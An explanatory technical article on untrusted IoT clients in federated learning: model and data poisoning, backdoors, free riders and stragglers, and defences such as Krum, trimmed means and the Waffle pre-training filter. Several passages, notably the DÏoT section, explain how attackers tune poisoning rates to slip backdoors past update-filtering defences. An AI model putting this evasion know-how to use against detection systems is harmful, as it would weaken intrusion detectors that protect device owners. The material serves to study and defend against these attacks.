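# Untrusted IoT devices in federated learning, and defences that filter and schedule them by trust

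## How federated learning uses IoT devices, and what the server cannot check

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed model to a central server. The server merges these models into a new shared version and sends that out for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, since typed messages and photos are private and bulky to upload.

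Much the same holds for the Internet of Things (IoT), the cameras, doorbells, wearables, meters and factory sensors that connect to a network. One factory may produce too little data to train a reliable quality-control model, yet its readings can reveal commercial secrets. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Federated Learning for Internet of Things* that an eavesdropper could infer a plant's capacity from its electricity use. With federated learning, several plants can train a shared model without sharing their readings.

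A client is a device that trains the model, though in IoT systems it may be a gateway that serves several small sensors. A round is one cycle of choosing clients, training, sending and merging. The client returns an update, which is either its new parameters (the numbers that make up the model) or the difference between them and the parameters it received. Client selection, or scheduling, is the server's choice of which clients train in a round.

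This process depends on clients doing the work the server assigns, which IoT clients may not do. *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons: attackers take over smart devices whose owners lack the skill to secure them; clients short of data fabricate updates; and others save power by skipping the training and returning a lightly edited copy of the model they received. Many defences therefore assign each client a trust score, which the server computes from evidence about the client's data, behaviour or updates. The server can act on this evidence before training (at recruitment or selection), during local training, after an update arrives, or over many rounds. Acting earlier saves more work, but the server has less evidence to use.

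### One round of federated averaging

The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg. At the start of a round the server draws a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each chosen client splits its data into small batches and adjusts the model after each batch, in the direction that reduces the model's error. One pass through all its data is a local epoch, and a client may make several before it replies. The server then computes a weighted average:

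w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the model that client k returned, nₖ is the number of training examples on that client, and n is the total number of examples across the clients taking part. Each client's weight is proportional to its number of examples.

This example has three clients and a model with a single parameter, currently 1.00. The last column repeats the round with client C's change reversed and multiplied by ten.

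| Client | Examples | Weight | Honest change | Change when C attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| C | 200 | 0.2 | +0.30 | −3.00 |
| Weighted average | | | +0.19 | −0.47 |

The parameter moves to 1.19 in the honest round but falls to 0.53 in the attacked round, although A and B hold 80% of the data and followed the procedure correctly. The server does the same calculation for every parameter, and a real model has many more of them. One of the small digit recognisers that McMahan and colleagues trained has 199,210.

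No choice of fixed weights prevents this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad client can force any weighted sum to any value, provided its own weight is not zero and it knows the other updates. In this literature, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction. To move the parameter by exactly −1.00, C would send −5.65. C could also raise its weight from a fifth to a half by falsely claiming to have 800 examples instead of 200.

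### What reaches the server

The server receives the updates, can time their arrival, and may ask devices to report their battery, memory, processor load and number of examples. These reports are only as reliable as the device that sends them. The server does not receive the data or the labels, and the basic protocol does not show which program the device ran. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, pointed out that existing frameworks do not verify that a client trained correctly, and that the server's limited view is deliberate, because the purpose of federated learning is to keep data from the server.

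Sometimes the server can read only the combined update, because a cryptographic technique called secure aggregation hides the individual ones. This protects privacy, since an update can leak information about the data used to compute it, but it also prevents the server from finding an abnormal update and tracing it to a client. A defence that scores individual updates needs them in readable form, which reduces privacy somewhat.

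According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), clients in the largest deployments have no addressable identifiers and each is likely to take part only once in a training task, so the server cannot build up a reputation for each client. A company with a few hundred registered gateways can do this more easily because the same devices return round after round.

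The server can detect a collapse in the shared model by watching its accuracy, but this is much less effective against a slow loss. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) explains that a provider whose model stalls at around 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%.

### Attacks, faults and honest differences

Data poisoning corrupts the training data but leaves the training program unchanged. The usual example is label flipping. For a detector with two classes, "normal" and "attack", the poisoned client swaps the two labels in its data and then trains as instructed, so its update is the genuine result of training on mislabelled data.

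In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, as client C did. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the simplest version as −λg in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, where g is the honest update and λ sets how much the attacker enlarges it. The attacker needs control of the device's software, which is harder to get than control of its data, but can then send any update, including one that no training data would produce.

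A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds and handles everything else correctly. An attacker can plant one through the data, the update or both. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stays high, so measuring it does not reveal the backdoor.

A free rider returns an update without doing the training. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) gives two motives, a lack of usable data and a wish to save processor time while still collecting the reward or the finished model. The simplest free rider returns the global model unchanged. If C had done this in the example above, the round would have gained +0.13 instead of +0.19. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) proves that this can succeed, and notes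 that defences that look for outliers would miss it because the returned model is identical to the server's. A subtler free rider submits the difference between the last two global models, which is roughly the average of the previous round's updates.

Stragglers are clients that fail to return an update in time, whether because of a weak processor, low bandwidth, a flat battery or a dropped connection. A server that waits for every client is only as fast as the slowest one. Avent and colleagues expect large deployments to lose 5% or more of the clients in a round.

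An honest client can look odd because its data differs from other clients' data. Data is non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when its distribution varies from client to client, as it nearly always does in IoT systems. Zhang and colleagues' IoT survey contrasts a surveillance camera, which records around the clock, with a doorbell, which produces data only now and then. Honest updates from the two will point in different directions. This is the main difficulty for every method that infers trust from updates, since a rare device and a poisoned one can look alike.

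Faulty devices can also send bad updates without any malicious intent. *Federated Learning with Unreliable Clients* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2021) models both malice and malfunction with one formula, which multiplies the client's true model by a factor between −1 and 1 and adds random noise. A factor of −1 represents sabotage, while noise alone may come from a defective sensor. The server does not need to tell the two apart to protect the model, but it does need to if it is going to ban clients.

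### Three rules for limiting outliers

Robust aggregation, the oldest family of defences, replaces the average with a rule that limits how far unusual updates can shift the result.

Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, chooses one update and discards the rest. Suppose n clients report and at most f of them are bad. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then returns the update with the smallest sum. If five clients send changes of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and −3.00, and f is 1, the server uses each update's two nearest neighbours. The change of 0.15 scores 0.005, the change of −3.00 scores about 19.5, and Krum returns 0.15. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so it does not cover the three-client example. Multi-Krum repeats the selection to pick several updates and averages them. Engineers have long preferred Multi-Krum because it gives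 better results, but Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove it robust, in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the values that the clients sent for that parameter and takes the middle one. In the attacked round above, the changes are −3.00, +0.10 and +0.20, so the median is +0.10 and the model still moves in the right direction. The median would be the same if C had sent −1,000,000.

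The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server removes a set fraction of the largest values and the same fraction of the smallest, then averages the rest. With three clients and one value cut from each end, only the median is left, but with twenty clients and two cut from each end, sixteen values still contribute, so the rule discards less information from honest clients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed both rules and showed that for well-behaved (strongly convex) problems, the trimmed mean's error shrinks about as fast as any method's can.

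These rules handle crude attacks well. Zhang and colleagues report in their benchmark that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median stop random noise and reversed updates. They also describe attacks that estimate the spread of honest updates and stay just inside it, which makes them hard to detect by distance. The rules can also reduce accuracy sharply on non-IID data. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, the trimmed mean 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9%, as one might expect from a rule that adopts a single client's update. If Krum selects an attacker's update, no honest updates dilute it, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their backdoor more effective.

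Robust aggregation also happens only after clients have sent their updates. In Yin and colleagues' algorithm, the server sends out the model, every client computes and transmits its update, and the server then takes a median or a trimmed mean. This can protect the model, but every client, honest or not, has already used battery power and bandwidth.

### What a round costs

A simple account has three entries. Every selected client spends computation on local training. It also spends transmission, once to download the model and once to upload the update. The server, and sometimes the client, spends effort on checking. The total for a round is

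cost = Σₖ (trainingₖ + transmissionₖ) + checking

summed over the selected clients. Work later discarded is not a fourth entry to add on top. It is the part of this total that buys nothing, and it needs its own line in the books.

In FedAvg, a client takes E × nₖ / B training steps per round, where E is the number of local epochs and B is the batch size. With five epochs and batches of 50, clients A, B and C take 50, 30 and 20 steps. If C finishes too late, a fifth of the round's training is wasted, along with C's download. The larger digit recogniser in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 1,663,370 parameters, so a client would transfer about 6.7 megabytes each way at four bytes per parameter. They treated computation on phones as negligible compared with communication, but that assumption does not hold for a battery-powered sensor with little memory, which has limited capacity for both.

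Some checks take far more computation than others. Krum compares every pair of updates, which means 45 comparisons for ten clients and about 12.5 million for the 5,000 that a large production system may select. The work for a median or trimmed mean grows only slightly faster than the number of clients. Norm-bounding takes even less computation. It shrinks any update longer than a set limit and then averages as usual. With a limit of 0.30, client C's −3.00 becomes −0.30 and the attacked round still gains +0.07.

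Computation is unnecessary when its result is discarded, duplicated or harmful. Discarded work includes the straggler's late update and the nine out of ten updates that Krum rejects, although Krum needs those nine for comparison. Work is duplicated when several sensors on one machine train on nearly the same readings, or when the server has to rerun a round. Harmful work is the worst, because a client with flipped labels uses as much energy as an honest one, and honest clients must then do more work to undo the result. After the attacked round in the table, the model needs about two and a half honest rounds of +0.19 to get back to 1.00.

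### When less computation lowers the risk, and when it raises it

A client that the server excludes before training cannot poison the model or use training resources. A small calculation shows how large this benefit of early filtering is.

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random each round. The chance that all 10 are honest is (90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91), or about 33%, so about 67% of rounds include at least one malicious client. If a filter removes eight malicious clients and two honest ones, two of the remaining 90 are malicious, and the chance of drawing at least one of them falls to about 21%.

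Filtering reduces the average number of malicious participants from 1 per round to 0.22. Each round still trains ten clients and uses about the same resources, but 92 filtered rounds deliver as many honest updates as 100 unfiltered ones. The server can spend the time and bandwidth saved from the other eight rounds on checks, although energy saved in the devices' batteries cannot power those checks. Checks remain necessary because each round still has a 21% chance of including a malicious participant, so the chance of at least one within ten rounds is about 91%.

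The chance per round depends on which clients the filter removes. It would rise to 71% if the filter removed ten honest clients and no malicious ones.

Training fewer clients per round saves work, but it can raise or lower the risk from attackers, depending on how the server combines the updates. Under plain averaging, one attacker is enough to wreck a round, so choosing fewer clients helps. The chance of including at least one malicious client drops from 67% with ten clients to 27% with three. Under a median or a trimmed mean, the danger is a round in which attackers make up at least half the group. That happens in about one round in 1,500 with ten clients and about one in 39 with three, so the smaller group should expect about thirteen such rounds in 500. Each attacker's update also makes up a third of an equal-weight average with three clients, instead of a tenth with ten.

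Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how many clients a robust rule needs. For 150 clients of which 15 are malicious, the server must draw at least 26 per round to be 99% sure that attackers never overwhelm the rule in 500 rounds. In an experiment with 30 malicious clients out of 150, training failed when the server drew fewer than 30. They also found a second, higher threshold beyond which extra clients hardly reduce the error that attackers cause. A server that wants to limit the number of clients it draws can fairly safely choose a number between the two thresholds. Ma and colleagues use a different method and reach a compatible result. If the share of unreliable behaviour stays fixed, their bound on the error improves as the number of clients grows, though their proof assumes a simpler (convex) learning problem and equal amounts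 of data on every client.

Reducing the training each client does also carries risk. When Allouah and colleagues raised the number of local steps from 5 to 35, accuracy under the stronger attacks increased. More steps average out the random noise in honest updates, which leaves attackers less noise to hide in. The benefit depends on making each step smaller as the number of steps grows.

Some honest devices are slow or low-powered. A server that drops them all saves time but loses any data that only they had recorded. The two honest clients that the filter removed above, for example, may have been the only doorbells in the fleet. Allouah and colleagues raise the same concern about robust aggregation, which may discard minority perspectives along with the outliers. Some methods, including FedProx, keep such devices by accepting partial work.

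How much poisoning matters depends on how many clients an attacker can control, and Shejwalkar and colleagues disagree with most of the field about that number. They consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for data poisoning in large phone fleets, and 0.01% for model poisoning, because breaking into phones and keeping control of them is expensive. By those limits, ten malicious clients in a hundred is an extreme case. When they tested attacks at these limits with plain averaging, data poisoning lowered CIFAR10 accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. In most rounds the server selected no compromised clients.

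The argument works well for phones but is weaker for IoT fleets, which are often small and may have nobody maintaining them. In a network of 100 gateways, one compromised gateway is 1% of the devices. That is ten times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for data poisoning and a hundred times the share they allow for model poisoning.

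## Poisoning and waste in a federated intrusion detector for IoT networks

The share of a fleet that an attacker controls depends partly on who made the devices. In November 2026, Google announced that it and its partners had dismantled a botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), the boxes came with the malware already installed, and Google held their manufacturer, Videostrong, responsible. The malware secretly rented out the owners' internet connections and committed advertising fraud. Experts involved expected the takedown to cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other compromised systems, including karaoke machines and healthcare devices.

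DÏoT is an intrusion detector for home networks that learns by federated learning and should catch hijacked devices. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) showed that such devices could poison the detector even though every federated client followed the procedure. Three of the paper's four authors had helped to design DÏoT the year before.

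### How DÏoT learns normal traffic

The clients in DÏoT are security gateways that also serve as home WiFi routers, so they can monitor everything the home's devices send and receive. Each gateway trains a separate model for each type of device it finds, such as a particular weather station. The model is a recurrent neural network, which reads its input in order, and it learns which sequences of packets that type of device normally produces. When a device sends a sequence that does not fit, the gateway raises an alarm.

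The server uses federated averaging to combine the gateways' models for each device type. A smart plug sends so little traffic that a single home would need a long time to collect enough for a stable model.

Nobody labels the training data. A gateway treats whatever its current model does not flag as normal, and trains on it.

### How hijacked devices poison honest gateways

The attacker controls some devices in people's homes but none of the gateways. A hijacked device adds a little attack traffic to its usual traffic. The gateway records and trains on both, then returns a genuine update. Checking the gateway's software would not reveal the attack, because the software is working properly.

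The gateway trains only on traffic that its current model doesn't flag, so the attack traffic has to evade that model. If the server rejects updates that differ markedly from the rest, the resulting update has to evade that check too. The attacker does both by adjusting the ratio of attack traffic to normal traffic, which Nguyen and colleagues call the poisoned data rate. Injecting the attack traffic while the device is busy also helps.

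To find the gateway's limit, the researchers added traffic from Mirai, an IoT malware, to 7,688 stretches of recorded traffic from five types of device until the detector responded. It responded at an average poisoning rate of 36.7%. They then simulated 100 gateways, each with about 3,000 packets from a Netatmo weather station. When 20 of the gateways were poisoned at a rate of 35%, the shared model accepted all the attack traffic as normal and still recognised all the genuine traffic. With five or fewer poisoned gateways, the backdoor did not let all the attack traffic through.

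Those figures apply to a server that averages updates without checking them. The researchers also poisoned 25 of the 100 gateways and tested a server that sorts the updates into two clusters and discards the smaller one. The server removed the poisoned updates when the poisoning rate was 30%. At 20% it missed them, and the backdoor was complete after three rounds. An attacker facing this defence would therefore have to give up the 35% rate, which was already close to the gateway's own limit. At 20%, the 25 gateways hold 15,000 attack packets, or about 5% of all the training data, which also includes 300,000 normal packets.

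Limiting the size of each update and adding random noise to the average did not help either. The backdoor was complete after four rounds at rates of 20% or more, and the heaviest noise cut accuracy on normal traffic to 94.2%.

Five percent is enough, probably because honest gateways have no Mirai traffic to train on, so their updates can't teach the model to reject it. Label flipping is harder because honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the same class. For example, in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of image classifiers, three malicious clients out of ten held 64.3% of the training images of circles and relabelled them as donuts. After 50 rounds, the shared model mistook 12.6% of circles for donuts. In another run, half the clients were malicious and held half the total weight, yet the error stayed at 0.6%, the same as with no attack. The error depended on how much of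 the circle data the attackers held, and the number of malicious clients was a poor predictor of the error.

The DÏoT experiment has limits. Its result for 20 gateways comes from a single device type, the researchers divided recorded traffic among simulated homes, and they assumed that the attacker knew every detail of the detector.

### Intrusion detectors under poisoning in 2026

Recent tests suggest that an undefended detector is still easy to backdoor. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, trained a detector with ten simulated clients on a standard network traffic dataset. The malicious clients used a trigger, a fixed shift in a few measurements of a traffic record, and trained the model to classify the altered record as harmless. With plain averaging, the trigger worked 84% of the time with one malicious client, 94% with two, and 99% with three or four.

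Halving the size of the trigger cut the backdoor's success rate to 40%, and doubling it raised the rate to nearly 100%. Results varied widely between runs, so Tusar and Sazid ran every setting six times. They warn that a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe. On a dataset of IoT traffic, a strong trigger worked on the undefended model only 33% of the time, which they attribute to a weak classifier. Differential privacy, which uses clipping and added noise during training, again failed to remove the backdoor. Even at the strictest setting, the backdoor worked 73% of the time.

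Overall accuracy also falls when many clients are malicious and clients' data differ sharply. *FedSecure* (Alkazaz, 2026) tested detectors on two IoT traffic datasets with up to 40% malicious clients. It measured performance with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed attacks and false alarms. In the worst setting, FedProx, which has no defence against poisoning, scored 0.35 and Krum scored 0.43. Alkazaz's method scored 0.70, which would still leave a network poorly guarded.

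Unlike in the other studies, poisoning barely affected the shared detector in *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026). Three clients each trained 100 decision trees, and the server pooled all 300 and let them vote. When one client flipped 60% of its labels, its own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, but the pooled detector's accuracy never moved by more than 0.02 percentage points, because the 200 trees from the honest clients outvoted the attacker's 100. This was a single small simulation, and the researchers expect a detector that averages parameters to do worse. The result suggests that some of the damage in the other studies comes from averaging, and that a server with its own test data could spot a client that flips many labels. A lighter attack would be much harder to spot, since the attacker's accuracy was still 99.82% when it flipped 20% of its labels.

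### What unreliable clients cost the others

Honest clients do their full share of training in a poisoned round, but a server that filters cautiously discards some of their work. In Tusar and Sazid's own defence, scoring takes the server 8 to 10 seconds, compared with about 230 seconds for client training. The server then drops two updates for every attacker it allows for. With ten clients and an allowance of two attackers, it drops four updates, so the training of at least two honest clients is wasted in every round.

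Ma and colleagues, whose model of unreliable clients covers both sabotage and malfunction, worked out how such clients slow learning down. They fixed the total number of training steps and varied how many a client takes between uploads, τ. Their upper limit on the final error rises with

(φ(τ) + U) / τ, where U = p × [(1 − α)Θ + 2σ / (π√M)]

Here φ(τ) measures how far the models of clients with different data diverge between uploads. U is the damage expected from unreliable uploads in each round. It depends on the probability p that a client's upload is unreliable, the factor α by which such a client multiplies its model, the maximum size Θ of the model's parameters, the noise level σ and the number of clients M.

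If every client is reliable, U is zero and clients should upload after every step, because φ is zero at τ = 1 and then grows faster than τ. If some clients are unreliable, each round adds a fixed amount of expected damage, so fewer rounds are better until drift does more damage than the extra rounds would. Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with 50 clients and 300 steps, and the best τ increased as clients became less reliable. When more than half of the uploads were unreliable, training could fail to converge. The clients in these experiments had similar data. In a fleet of cameras and doorbells, whose data differ more, the drift would be larger and the best τ smaller.

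The formula also qualifies the finding that a larger fleet tolerates unreliable clients better, because M appears only in the noise term. Adding clients averages out the errors of faulty sensors, but it does not reduce the damage from clients that reverse their models if the proportion of such clients stays fixed.

Longer local training between uploads protects the model but does not reduce the devices' computation. Suppose each of the 50 clients trains for 300 steps and has a 10% chance of corrupting each upload. Uploading every 10 steps takes 30 rounds and produces about 150 corrupted uploads, while uploading every 100 steps takes 3 rounds and produces about 15. In both cases, the corrupted uploads contain about 1,500 of the fleet's 15,000 training steps, but uploading every 100 steps cuts transmission by 90%.

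Detecting unreliable clients recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In one test, Ma and colleagues gave four groups of clients a 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% chance of behaving unreliably. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 88% when all clients were reliable. With unreliable clients, it was 80% to 81% using the researchers' own detector and 71% to 73% using Krum.

Free riders do a different kind of harm by slowing training, which leaves honest devices with more work. The averaging rule gives a rough estimate of how much. Suppose two of ten equally weighted clients return the model unchanged. Each round then moves the model 80% as far, so training that took 100 rounds takes about 125. The eight honest clients together carry out 1,000 rounds of local training, as many as all ten would have done, so each does 25% more. Transmissions also rise from 1,000 to 1,250, because free riders still download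 and upload the model. The estimate assumes that progress is proportional to the size of the average update, and it ignores what the model would have learned from the free riders' data.

A hijacked device can also waste time by withholding its update. In their survey of IoT systems, Zhang and colleagues observe that most federated learning research assumes that the server waits for every client. They describe an alternative, FedBuff, in which the server collects updates as they arrive and revises the model once it has a set number. Stragglers no longer block a round, but fast devices influence the model more than slow ones. This could benefit free riders, because a client that skips training can reply almost at once.

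### How many compromised clients are realistic?

Most of the attacks above involve at least 10% of clients, which Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic. They point out that for an app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million hijacked phones. At the highest shares they consider realistic, 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, plain averaging usually still produced a usable model. On a benchmark of shopping records, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 85.3%. Model poisoning lowered it to 76.4%, but simple defences prevented most of the damage. With norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

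Much of this resilience comes from random selection. If a server draws 50 clients from a very large fleet, the chance of including at least one compromised client is as follows.

| Compromised share of the fleet | Rounds with at least one compromised client |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 10% | 99.5% |

The DÏoT results are consistent with this, since the backdoor fell short when at most 5% of gateways were poisoned. The disagreement is about which row of the table describes an IoT fleet.

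Shejwalkar and colleagues justify their limits by the cost of a botnet. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent an existing botnet, or compromise a popular app, and then stay hidden from security software. At $25 each, 1.3 million devices would cost over $32 million. Videostrong avoided this cost because it was selling the boxes. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that the company passed Google's certification tests by loading the malicious code only after a box first started up. The malware then switched off Android's built-in app checks and reinstalled itself if the owner removed it. Google has since changed its review process.

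A manufacturer's backdoor also concentrates the compromised devices. If 1.3 million compromised devices were spread evenly over a billion, they would make up 0.13%, very close to the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning. But a hotel chain that had put one of the affected boxes in every room could have found nearly its whole fleet compromised. DÏoT is especially exposed because it trains one model per device type, so its risk depends on the compromised share among homes with that device. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that an attacker would reach fewer than half of the gateways, given the effort of hijacking devices one by one, but a backdoor installed at the factory removes that effort.

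Fleets of gateways also fall between the two kinds of system that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider. Random selection protects the first kind, which has thousands to billions of clients. The second has at most a hundred, typically banks or hospitals, which all take part in every round and rely on professional maintenance. A hundred home gateways would have neither protection, because the fleet is small enough for every client to take part in every round and nobody maintains the devices behind the routers.

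Their experiments also leave out backdoors. They measured the loss of overall accuracy, and by that measure the attack on DÏoT did no harm, because the model still recognised all normal traffic. The simple defences they recommend would not have stopped it either. Capping the data each client contributes has little effect when the attack traffic is a fifth of the normal amount, and Nguyen and colleagues' attack succeeded despite a limit on the size of updates.

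Their argument about motive holds up better. They wrote that anyone with a large botnet could make money more directly through stolen logins or advertising fraud, and the TV boxes were used for advertising fraud, among other things. But an intrusion detector is an unusual target because it threatens the botnet itself, so the botnet's operator has more reason to make it miss attacks than to spoil a phone keyboard's word suggestions.

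The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are therefore reasonable for a large and varied fleet of phones. An operator of IoT devices would do better to count how many run the same firmware and test defences against losing the largest such group all at once.

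## Excluding corrupted clients before training starts (Waffle)

A server must identify a bad client before the first round to avoid training on it at all. At that point there are no updates to compare, so the only evidence is the client's data, which the server is not supposed to see. *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026) proposes a method called Waffle, in which each client sends a short numerical summary instead of the data itself. The server then excludes the clients whose summaries look corrupted.

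Waffle targets two kinds of damage to the data, random noise and blur. Licciardi and colleagues call a client with either kind malicious, whether the cause is an attacker or a worn or miscalibrated sensor.

### How the server screens clients

The server first trains a detector on public data of the same type as the clients' data. For images, this means the same resolution and number of colour channels. The server divides the public images among simulated clients and adds noise or blur of random severity to the images of half of these clients, so it can label each client as clean or corrupted. It then computes a summary of each client's data and trains a small neural network to distinguish summaries of clean data from summaries of corrupted data, using a new set of simulated clients in each of 100 passes. The public images do not need to show the same objects as the clients' images, because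 the detector relies on grain and lost detail.

The real clients then compute the same summary in two steps. The first is principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a dataset varies most. For a set of photos, each pattern has the shape of a photo. The client adds up the strongest few:

x̂ = Σᵢ (λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ) × vᵢ

Here vᵢ is a pattern and λᵢ is the amount of variation along it. If three patterns account for 6, 3 and 1 units of variation, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

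In the second step, the client applies one of two transforms to x̂. One is the Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into regular waves, from broad to fine, and records how strong each wave is. Blur weakens the fine waves, and noise strengthens waves that are weak in a clean picture. However, a small distortion, such as a slight stretch, can greatly change the values for the fine waves.

The wavelet scattering transform uses short ripples instead of waves that span the whole picture. In Waffle, the client slides ripples of three sizes and six orientations across x̂, records how strongly each one matches at each point, ignores the sign, and averages the results over neighbourhoods of about eight pixels. Averaging ensures that a small shift or stretch barely changes the result. It also discards information, so x̂ is hard to recover.

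Each client sends its summary once, which is only 16 numbers in the wavelet version. The server runs the detector on each summary, drops every client it flags, and begins ordinary training with the rest.

### Two lemmas about removing bad clients

Licciardi and colleagues support exclusion with two lemmas. Both assume that the server takes a simple average of K models, B from honest clients and M from malicious ones, and that the models are independent random draws. Honest models have mean θ_b and variance σ_b², and malicious models have mean θ_m and variance σ_m².

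The first lemma concerns bias. If the two means differ, the expected average is

θ_b + (M / K) × (θ_m − θ_b)

With 40 malicious clients out of 100, the average is therefore 40% of the way from the honest mean to the malicious mean. Removing the malicious clients removes this error.

The second lemma covers malicious models that have the right mean but scatter more widely. The full average then has variance (Bσ_b² + Mσ_m²) / K², while an average of the honest models alone has variance σ_b² / B. The honest-only average is more precise when

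σ_m² > (2 + M / B) × σ_b²

With 40 malicious clients, excluding them makes the result more precise only if their variance is more than 2.67 times the honest variance. With 90, it has to be more than 11 times. Below these thresholds, excluding them makes the result less precise, because even a noisy model helps to cancel random error.

Licciardi and colleagues claim that removing clients gives tighter error bounds than robust aggregation alone, but their two lemmas, though correct, compare exclusion only with plain averaging. The lemmas also assume that the filter is perfect and that all honest clients share a single mean. The second assumption would not hold for a fleet of cameras and doorbells.

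### Who remains after filtering

The experiments used 100 simulated clients and three standard image datasets: FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in 10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (similar photos in 100 classes). Recall is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious. The table gives both for the wavelet version, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

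| Dataset | Malicious at start | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Malicious left | Honest left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 92.9 ± 1.0 | 97.6 ± 1.0 | 3 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 75.1 ± 1.2 | 93.1 ± 1.2 | 10 | 58 |
| FashionMNIST | 40 | 58.2 ± 1.1 | 96.3 ± 1.1 | 17 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 83.8 ± 0.5 | 100 | 15 | 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 100 | 29 | 10 |
| FashionMNIST | 90 | 49.1 ± 0.2 | 100 | 46 | 10 |

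The filter works well on CIFAR-10 and moderately well on the other datasets when 40 clients are malicious. The bias on CIFAR-10 would shrink from 40% of the distance between the two means to about 5%, according to the first lemma's formula.

Waffle's results with 90 malicious clients are weaker than they look. Flagging clients at random would already give a precision of about 90%, which makes the perfect precision that Licciardi and colleagues stress less impressive. After filtering, malicious clients still outnumber honest ones on all three datasets, and on FashionMNIST they make up 82% of those left. A median or trimmed mean would still fail in such a group, so the server could not rely on robust aggregation to handle the malicious clients the filter missed, even though Licciardi and colleagues present Waffle as free of the 50% limit on robust aggregation.

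How much training the filter saves depends on how the server chooses clients. In these experiments, the server drew 10 clients per round for 500 rounds with or without the filter, so filtering shifted training runs from malicious to honest clients without reducing the total. The expected number of malicious clients per round fell from 4 to about 0.5 on CIFAR-10 with 40 malicious clients, but only from 9 to 8.2 on FashionMNIST with 90.

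In a small fleet where every client trains in every round, the filter would cut the number of training runs per round from 100 to about 62 for CIFAR-10 and 56 for FashionMNIST. The reduction is larger for FashionMNIST because there were more malicious clients to remove, although the filter protects the model less in that case.

The filter adds computation on each client. Licciardi and colleagues estimate that principal component analysis takes roughly nD² + D³ operations for n examples with D values each. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 values, and each client would hold about 500 photos, so the total is about 34 billion operations. That is roughly equal to 35 local epochs on the small network they trained (LeNet-5), while the average client in their experiments trains for only 50. The table of covariances would also take up about 38 megabytes, too much for many sensors. A standard shortcut avoids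 most of this computation and memory use by comparing the 500 photos with one another instead of the 3,072 values, which brings the work below that of one local epoch. Without the shortcut, running the filter on a fleet of weak devices could use up much of the computation it saves. The image experiments ran on a laptop, so they include no measurements from IoT hardware.

### The effect on the final model

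The next table shows the accuracy of the final model under federated averaging, in per cent. The error bars are two standard deviations.

| Dataset | No malicious clients | No filter | Fourier filter | Wavelet filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 75.5 ± 1.7 | 73.7 ± 1.3 | 73.8 ± 1.1 | 74.9 ± 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.3 ± 0.5 | 48.7 ± 1.3 | 47.1 ± 0.4 | 49.6 ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.0 ± 1.3 | 16.4 ± 0.1 | 11.6 ± 0.2 | 16.5 ± 1.0 |

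The attack barely hurt the model, so the wavelet filter had little to recover. Its three gains are small, and all lie within the error bars. On CIFAR-10, it recovers 0.9 of the 1.6 points lost to the attack.

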